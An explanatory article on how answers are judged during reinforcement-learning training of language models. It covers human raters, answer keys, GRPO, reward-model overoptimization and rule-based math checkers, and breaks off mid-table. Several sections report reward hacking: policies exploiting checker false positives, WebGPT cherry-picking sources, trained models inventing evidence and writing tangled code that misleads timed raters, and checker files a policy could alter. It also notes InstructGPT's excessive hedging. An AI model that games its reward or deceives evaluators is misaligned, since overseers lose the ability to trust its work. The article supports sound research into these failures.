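# Checking answers at scale when training language models: human raters, answer keys and automated checkers

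## Why every training answer needs a verdict

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. They then train it further to make its answers more useful or more often correct, and much of this later training uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a person or a program gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

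On questions with right and wrong answers, the reward comes from a verdict, which is a judgement that a particular answer is right or wrong. The verdict can come from a paid person, a program that compares the answer with a stored one, a test that runs the answer when the answer is code, or a second language model. Any automatic procedure that gives verdicts is a checker (many papers say "verifier"), and a checker that is a language model is a model grader (or "LLM judge"). The training procedure has no other information about which answers are right, so a wrong verdict changes the policy as much as a right one.

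### The training loop

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, describes a training cycle. The model produces several answers to each of several questions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the correct ones. The cycle then repeats, eventually returning to the same questions. One of his examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a typeset box so that a program can find it. The program compares that answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. It doesn't check the working, so a model that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out would receive the same reward.

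Many requests have no single correct answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good answer has to be clear, complete and helpful as well as accurate. For requests like this, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human ratings of a set of answers, train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). People rate only a sample of the answers, and the reward model predicts how they would have rated the rest. Because it imitates their ratings, it reproduces their weaknesses as raters along with their preferences.

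Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. The name comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards. It changed the name because some tasks, such as writing a program, have many correct solutions, and a test can recognise a correct one even if nobody has stored it.

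### From verdicts to an update

A common way of turning verdicts into changes to the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method it replaced needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of answers to one question and measures each answer against the others. The result is the answer's advantage:

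advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a question, two of them right, and the checker makes no mistakes. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software differs in how it computes a standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the formula gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

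If the checker rejects one of the two right answers, perhaps because of the way the policy wrote it, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331. The rejected answer gets about −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, instead of the +1.73 it would have had with a correct verdict, so training makes it less likely. The table also shows the opposite mistake, where the checker accepts a wrong answer.

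| Answers and verdicts | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, no mistakes | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two right, one of them rejected | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Two right, one wrong answer also accepted | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None right, one wrong answer accepted | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Same verdict on all eight | 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

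Whenever the group contains both kinds of verdict, accepted answers get a positive number and rejected ones a negative number, so the verdict sets the direction of the change and the rest of the group sets its size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. This is a problem for hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker rejects them all, the model learns nothing from the group. If the checker accepts one, that wrong answer receives +2.65, the strongest push in the table. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division, which changes the sizes but not the signs.

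In the basic form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. One failed comparison at the end of a long, correct derivation therefore counts against every step.

### How many verdicts a run needs

For example, a training run of 1,000 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, needs 1,000 × 128 × 8 = 1,024,000 verdicts. At three minutes each, they would take one person 51,200 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work. Three minutes is the limit Wen and colleagues set their raters for judging an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They allowed ten minutes for a computer program. At ten minutes each, the verdicts would take about 171,000 hours.

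These settings are ordinary. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained three small models with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, and kept versions from steps 320 to 500, after roughly 330,000 to 510,000 verdicts. *EchoRL* (2026) ran 500 to 700 steps at the same batch size. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used sixteen answers per question over 800 steps, which comes to about 1.6 million verdicts. Training R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), took about 5.3 million.

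Hiring more raters would not remove the difficulty, because the answers do not exist in advance. Each update changes the policy, which then writes the next batch. In the illustration, a step produces 1,024 answers, so 1,024 people working at once could rate them in three minutes, but they would then have to wait for the next batch and repeat this a thousand times.

### Knowing the answer and comparing with it

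A verdict requires knowledge of the right answer and a procedure for comparing a response with that knowledge. A human rater supplies both together, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate. An automatic system stores the knowledge in an answer key (the stored reference answers) or a set of tests, and uses a checker to make the comparison.

The answer key and the checker can each fail while the other works. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a key that holds "1/2" and a policy that answers "0.5". The key is correct, but a checker that compares the two character by character rejects the answer. If the key is wrong, even a checker that compares perfectly will grade answers against the mistake. Gupta and Joshi also point to the step before the comparison, when a program has to find the final answer in a long response, and to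 setups in which the policy can alter the checker's files. Some newer methods do without either the stored key or the checker, for instance by using the policy's own majority answer as the key, or by rewarding the policy for assigning a high probability to the stored answer.

Automating the checking changes what work people do. Instead of rating answers, as in RLHF, people in RLVR write the answer keys. Wen and colleagues used two collections that show the effort involved. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, three to five people with no time limit settled the right choice for each question. For APPS, a set of programming problems, people wrote an average of 34 tests per problem, also with no time limit. Where a question has no single right answer, someone can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers to that question. Someone also has to audit the checker by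 reading a sample of its verdicts and counting the wrong ones.

The work of preparing answer keys grows with the number of questions, whereas rating grows with the number of answers. If the run in the illustration draws on 16,000 questions, each comes up eight times, with eight answers each time, so one key is used for 64 verdicts. Even if a person spent a full hour on every key, the total would be less than a third of the rating time, and the keys could be reused in the next run. However, a wrong key can spoil all 64 verdicts.

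Ideally, the designer would use the true reward, which Wen and colleagues describe as typically the combined judgement of several experts without time limits, and too expensive for training at scale. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the ideal automatic checker also often costs too much or cannot be built, so a cheaper, flawed one takes its place.

### Looking right and being right

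Hurried raters are a poor substitute for unhurried ones because they tend to judge fluency, confidence and tidy structure, which they can see quickly. Checking whether a statement is true takes longer, because the rater has to look up a source or redo a calculation.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online workers to mark specific errors in model outputs, and asked other workers to give the same outputs an overall score. The workers agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less on whether it had made a factual error (0.64). Refusals lowered the overall scores most, and factual errors lowered them far less. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the workers' marks with their own careful annotation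 of 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers used their own judgement as the "expert" standard, which they admit is not strictly unbiased. The models are also old, but the weakness lies in the raters, who have no new reason to open a source when answers are better written.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on the task. Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, since the obvious check is to add them again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. In an extreme case from the theory of computation, anyone can write a program that eventually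 stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, and he offers no measurement for it. Some of his examples also make checking look easier than it is. He suggests that any layperson can quickly verify that a large website works properly, but a layperson clicking through the pages would notice a broken button and miss a security hole. How easy a task is to check depends on what the designer wants the verdict to cover.

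More practically, he observes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer to a competition mathematics problem is hard to check from scratch but trivial to check with an answer key. Good tests can quickly check code that would be tedious to read for errors. In both cases, someone has done the hard work beforehand, once per question, and the checker reuses it for every answer.

### Kinds of wrong verdict

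A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects, like the "0.5" above. What counts as a mistake depends on the true reward. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct result, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps, like the lucky 77, is also a false positive.

Egashira and colleagues also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Among right answers, or among wrong ones, a random error is equally likely whatever the question or the content of the answer. A rater whose finger slips on one answer in fifty makes random errors. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer. In one of their experiments, the checker rejected right answers that contained a particular typesetting mark for formulas. In another, it accepted wrong answers to arithmetic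 problems if they were close enough to the true result.

The policy can't learn to cause or avoid a random error, because nothing in its writing triggers the error. It can learn to avoid a systematic false negative, for example by leaving out the feature that triggers it. A systematic false positive is more dangerous. If a checker accepts every answer that contains the word "Certainly", and the policy sometimes writes that word, then those answers earn rewards, the word becomes more frequent, and more wrong answers pass. Such a false positive is exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to cause it. A systematic false positive is not exploitable if the policy never produces the feature that triggers it, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

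When the policy finds a type of wrong answer that the checker accepts, the measured reward goes up while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent, because the update rule strengthens whatever the checker accepts. It also makes error rates hard to rely on. Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it, so an error rate measured before training may no longer hold a few dozen steps later.

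## Human raters judging whole answers: InstructGPT, WebGPT and an experiment with timed raters

Before answer keys became common in this kind of training, developers relied on people's opinions of whole answers. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows requests instead of just continuing text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI recruited its raters, whom they call labellers, and used their ratings.

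### Choosing and instructing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the training-data supplier Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test with four parts, none of which dealt directly with checking facts. They flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on both. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, for which the researchers looked for a score of about six out of seven. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

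The labellers who passed received training, detailed written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered their questions. When they produced training data, their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed this order because truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about".

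InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening and did not use to produce training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement was lower in an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of comparisons in one task and 46% in another, where guessing would have given 25%.

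If every pair of answers had a correct ranking and labellers made mistakes independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller was right roughly 84% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because some disagreements are matters of taste, or lower, because two labellers who make the same mistake count as agreeing. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second rating to reveal a mistake.

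### From rankings to a reward model

A labeller saw between four and nine answers to the same request and ranked them. This is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers then trained a reward model to give each answer a score. For every pair, training reduced this quantity:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

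The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order.

The rankings covered about 33,000 requests. The reinforcement learning stage drew on another 31,000, with no human labels at all.

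Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of labellers they had not been trained on. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group, which is about as well as another labeller could.

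The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the request, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

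InstructGPT hedged too much, and the researchers suspect this is because they instructed labellers to reward modesty about one's knowledge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome because too many factors were involved.

Ouyang and colleagues also report that the labellers who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. This partly addresses a warning from the 2019 project, whose researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose ratings trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting their quirks. New raters protect against one person's quirks but not against a weakness that most people share, such as trusting a fluent answer.

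### Giving raters sources to check

A few months before InstructGPT, another OpenAI team tried to save raters time looking up facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, save quotations from the pages it opened, and then write an answer with numbered references to those quotations. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

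WebGPT's raters judged whether each claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge, and did not have to decide whether it was true. For each comparison, a rater read two answers and their references, judged how trustworthy the references were, marked the support for each claim, and chose the better answer overall. The researchers made most of these steps optional in nine out of ten comparisons, but a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. At that rate, the roughly 21,500 comparisons took nearly 3,600 hours. The 56 contractors were generally well educated, and five of them supplied about half the data.

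WebGPT's more careful procedure produced no higher agreement than InstructGPT's simpler one. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two projects had different tasks and Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement. They trained the reward model only on the raters' final choices. Adding some of the more detailed marks did not make the model significantly more accurate. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.8%.

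Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. A new group of raters saw the model's answers with the references removed and preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

However, checking support is easier than checking truth only because raters read just the evidence the model chose, so they cannot see what it omitted. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted a web page. The researchers add that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications,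 and that citations made the answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

### When the policy outruns the reward model

WebGPT's reward model was also easy to over-optimise, which is a form of reward hacking where the target is a reward model. The researchers used the reward model in two ways. They trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning, and they also had the policy write up to 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to those of a model that had only imitated human demonstrations 68% of the time. For the reinforcement-learning model, the figure was 58%. Combining the two methods gave little further benefit, and one explanation the researchers offer is that both optimise against the same reward model.

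Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score along the way. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the answers that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the old policy. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

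gold score gained = d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The first term is the benefit of training, and the second is the growing harm from the proxy's mistakes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain disappears when d is e (about 2.72) times as large as at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of about 20, and at about 148 the policy would be no better than when it started.

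Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, and both InstructGPT and WebGPT used this penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies did not over-optimise less, at least as measured by the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

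*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and that the same formula fits them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

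In all three studies, the researchers use a model in place of human raters to measure success. The studies can show that a policy is moving away from the kind of answers that model rates highly, but not whether a person reading the answers would notice.

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues tested this with people. They compare the true reward with two stand-ins: the human reward, which is one person's verdict under a time limit, and the training reward, which is an automatic imitation of that verdict. Reinforcement learning raises the training reward. If the imitation has the same weaknesses as human judgment, the human reward may rise too, while the true reward stays the same. A developer who asks people to evaluate the model will then think it has improved when it hasn't.

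The researchers chose two tasks whose true reward they could compute. For the reading task, they took questions from QuALITY and reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, they took problems from APPS and counted a program as correct if it passed every APPS test for its problem. Both policies were small models with about 7 billion parameters.

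They trained the reading policy twice, once with a task-specific reward model and once with a general one. The task-specific model was trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general model was trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with those of real raters, compared with 0.63 between one real rater and another.

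The researchers hired 45 people on Upwork to judge the reading answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept 35 after a training round. They dismissed those with very low accuracy, particularly people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. Raters had up to three minutes for reading and ten for programs, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each comparison used 250 questions.

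A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, the pay depended on confidence: $9 for being right and certain, $4 for being right and fairly sure, $2 for being unsure or for being wrong and fairly sure, and $1 for being wrong and certain. A rater who thought the odds were even would expect $5 from claiming to be certain and $2 from choosing "unsure". The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately discouraged raters from choosing "unsure", so the confidence ratings are a poor measure of how sure people were. The pay scheme was the same before and after training, so it does not explain the difference between the two.

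| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated rater | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters accepted far more of these answers after training, even though the answers were still wrong. In the first run, raters reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

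Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading runs and for 90% in the programming run, so a few gullible raters can't account for the increase. Raters also kept trying. On reading questions they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

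### How the answers got past the raters

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, which raters noticed, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the model still made errors, but they were less obvious because its arguments stayed on one side and included plausible statistics or selective quotations from the passage.

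The programs changed in a similar way. Raters often began by looking for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied on running tests instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the collection. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the rater found its mistake because the layout was clearer.

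The assertive wording that Hosking and colleagues studied is one way this could happen. Raters miss more errors in assertive answers and also prefer them to cautious ones. A reward model that imitates raters will therefore tend to score assertive wording highly, and that wording makes errors harder for later raters to catch. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences does make models more assertive. InstructGPT's hedging shows that instructions to raters can have the opposite effect, since its labellers were told to reward modesty. In both cases the model learned a style that raters could see at a glance.

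To check whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted grew much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, training had rewarded only the choice of option, not the argument for it, so the arguments were unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who compared models by approval alone could have rejected the more accurate one.

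### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024. More capable models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they also write more persuasively, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger. The researchers note that they did not vary the skill of the raters and asked only whether answers were right or wrong. Raters asked for more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

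Raters used all or nearly all of the time allowed, which suggests that some would have caught more errors with more time. But commercial rating is often even quicker. Wen and colleagues mention that anonymous users of public comparison sites may spend about a minute.

The programming run is weaker evidence about reward models because it did not use one. Any policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The result is still informative because the policy's faulty programs often passed tests that the raters later wrote themselves, which the policy had not been trained on. The reading runs avoid this problem because both used reward models fitted to real people's judgements. None of those judgements came from the 35 people whom the trained models then misled, so the models had learned to exploit weaknesses that people have in common, which InstructGPT's check with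 new labellers would not have detected.

### More time and more raters

Giving raters more time may not be enough to keep them from being misled. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet the policy trained with that reward model misled the timed raters about as much as the other policy did. However, those people judged arguments written by humans or GPT-4, and nobody tested whether raters without a time limit would have caught the trained policy's errors.

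Raters miss errors even when they take their time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed short pieces of code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They still found fewer of the planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mostly to the contractors' reviews being short, then to gaps in their specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. At 50 minutes each, a million verdicts would take more than 400 years of full-time work. Specialists would fill some of the knowledge gaps but charge more, and their time may be better spent writing rubrics than rating answers.

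Using several raters per answer helps, but shared mistakes seem to limit the gain. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common verdict among an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that raters tend to get the same sentences wrong, so extra votes on those sentences mostly repeat the error.

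### Raters with an automatic critic

McAleese and colleagues instead trained a model, CriticGPT, to help the rater. It reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages that may be wrong. To train it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one as a reviewer would. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

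On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers, though that selection is a large part of its value.

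CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than human reviewers did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted those they didn't believe raised fewer false alarms than the model alone, but more than people working alone. Their reviews were much more thorough than unaided ones, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones, and the researchers do not know which balance would be best for training.

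They also did not train a policy on the improved ratings, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, though they say it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. If thousands of raters all read comments from the same critic, they all miss what it misses, and errors that used to vary from person to person become systematic.

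*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies on how hard it is to help people judge a system that they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Jain and colleagues looked at which kinds of help work. They built a fact-checking model that searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict and a confidence level. Working alone, the model was right on 87.7% of their sentences, well above the human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

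The researchers then tried ten ways of assisting people. When raters saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This resembles WebGPT's use of references, with the important difference that a separate model, not the policy being judged, gathered the evidence. But as raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate than they were without help.

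## Answer keys compared by rules: DeepSeek-R1 and the mathematics checkers

With an answer key, nobody has to read the policy's answers. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, an early and widely used set of 8,500 school mathematics problems with answer keys. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues explain in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that people wrote the problems from scratch because collecting them automatically from existing sources tends to introduce errors. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the answer is the number each person eats (six). Based on how often workers agreed on the answers, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained a serious error.

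Cobbe and colleagues then had a model write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. This produced 750,000 verdicts without anyone reading a solution. They used the verdicts to train a second model, rather than for reinforcement learning. The second model learned to predict the verdict on a solution, and they used it to pick the most promising of 100 solutions to a new problem. They acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning and are still labelled right.

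### From GSM8K to DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe that introduced the name RLVR, brought the same comparison into reinforcement learning. The team applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Results improved on tests like GSM8K and stayed about the same on other tasks.

The best-known use of the method is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, or whether a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model wrote its reasoning between a pair of tags. If each part was worth one point, a wrong answer in the right format earned as much as a right answer in the wrong format. However, GRPO compares answers only within a group. Once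 every answer in a group uses the tags, the format reward raises all the scores by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, leaving only differences in accuracy.

R1-Zero's training went through its set of questions 1.6 times, which implies that the set held about 208,000 questions and that each answer key was used for about 26 verdicts. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

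DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. For the finished model, R1, they still needed reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, which have no answer key. They used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

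Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, but they cover only what the rules check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance.

### How a checker compares two answers

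A rule-based checker starts by finding the final answer in the response, so DeepSeek told its model to put the answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to ten points.

Next, the checker tidies both answers. It may remove spaces, dollar signs and units, and replace equivalent typesetting commands with a single version. For example, LaTeX, the typesetting language that most of these models use for formulas, has two common commands for a fraction that differ only in print size.

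The checker then compares the answer with the key. One checker that Xin (2026) tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* tries three methods in turn. It first checks whether the two strings of characters match exactly. If they don't, it compares the answers as numbers and accepts a difference of up to 0.01% of the key. If that fails too, it passes both answers to SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra.

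Suppose the key is "1/2" and the policy answers "0.5". Tidying cannot make these strings equal, so the exact match fails. The numerical comparison turns 1/2 into 0.5, finds no difference and accepts the answer. Some programs can read only plain decimals at this stage, so "1/2" goes on to the algebra program, which reads it as a division, subtracts 0.5 and gets zero.

A harder pair comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), who list many such cases in *TinyV*:

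key: log 2 ÷ (log 2 − log 3)

answer: −ln 2 ÷ (ln 3 − ln 2)

The strings differ almost everywhere, but both formulas come to about −1.71, so a checker that can evaluate logarithms will accept the answer. A checker that relies on algebra needs two steps to show that the formulas are equal. First, a natural logarithm (ln) is a constant multiple of an ordinary one (log), and the constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Second, moving the minus sign into the brackets turns ln 3 − ln 2 into ln 2 − ln 3.

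When an answer contains a variable, the checker has to use algebra. To compare (1 − p²)/3 with (−p² + 1)/3, it subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is zero. But subtraction does not work for every pair. If the key is the interval (−∞, −5) and the policy writes "k < −5", the checker needs a special rule for converting inequalities into intervals. No mathematical rule will help when the key is "any odd number of participants" and the policy writes "odd".

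The numerical tolerance lets the checker accept 85.71 for 600/7, which most people would want, since the two differ by only 0.005%, but it also lets the checker accept 10,001 for 10,000. Xin tried answers that were wrong by one and found that this checker rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. Three other checkers rejected every one. A policy would struggle to exploit the tolerance, because its answer must first come within 0.01% of the right one, but it could still learn that the last digit of a large count does not matter.

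### Right answers that checkers reject

Xin measured how often checkers reject right answers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the individual cases. Xin tested four checker configurations this way, two of which are settings of the same program, Math-Verify.

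| Checker | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Share of failures from spaces and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying, then exact match | 28,570 | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| Exact match, then number, then algebra | 31,266 | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 93.0% |
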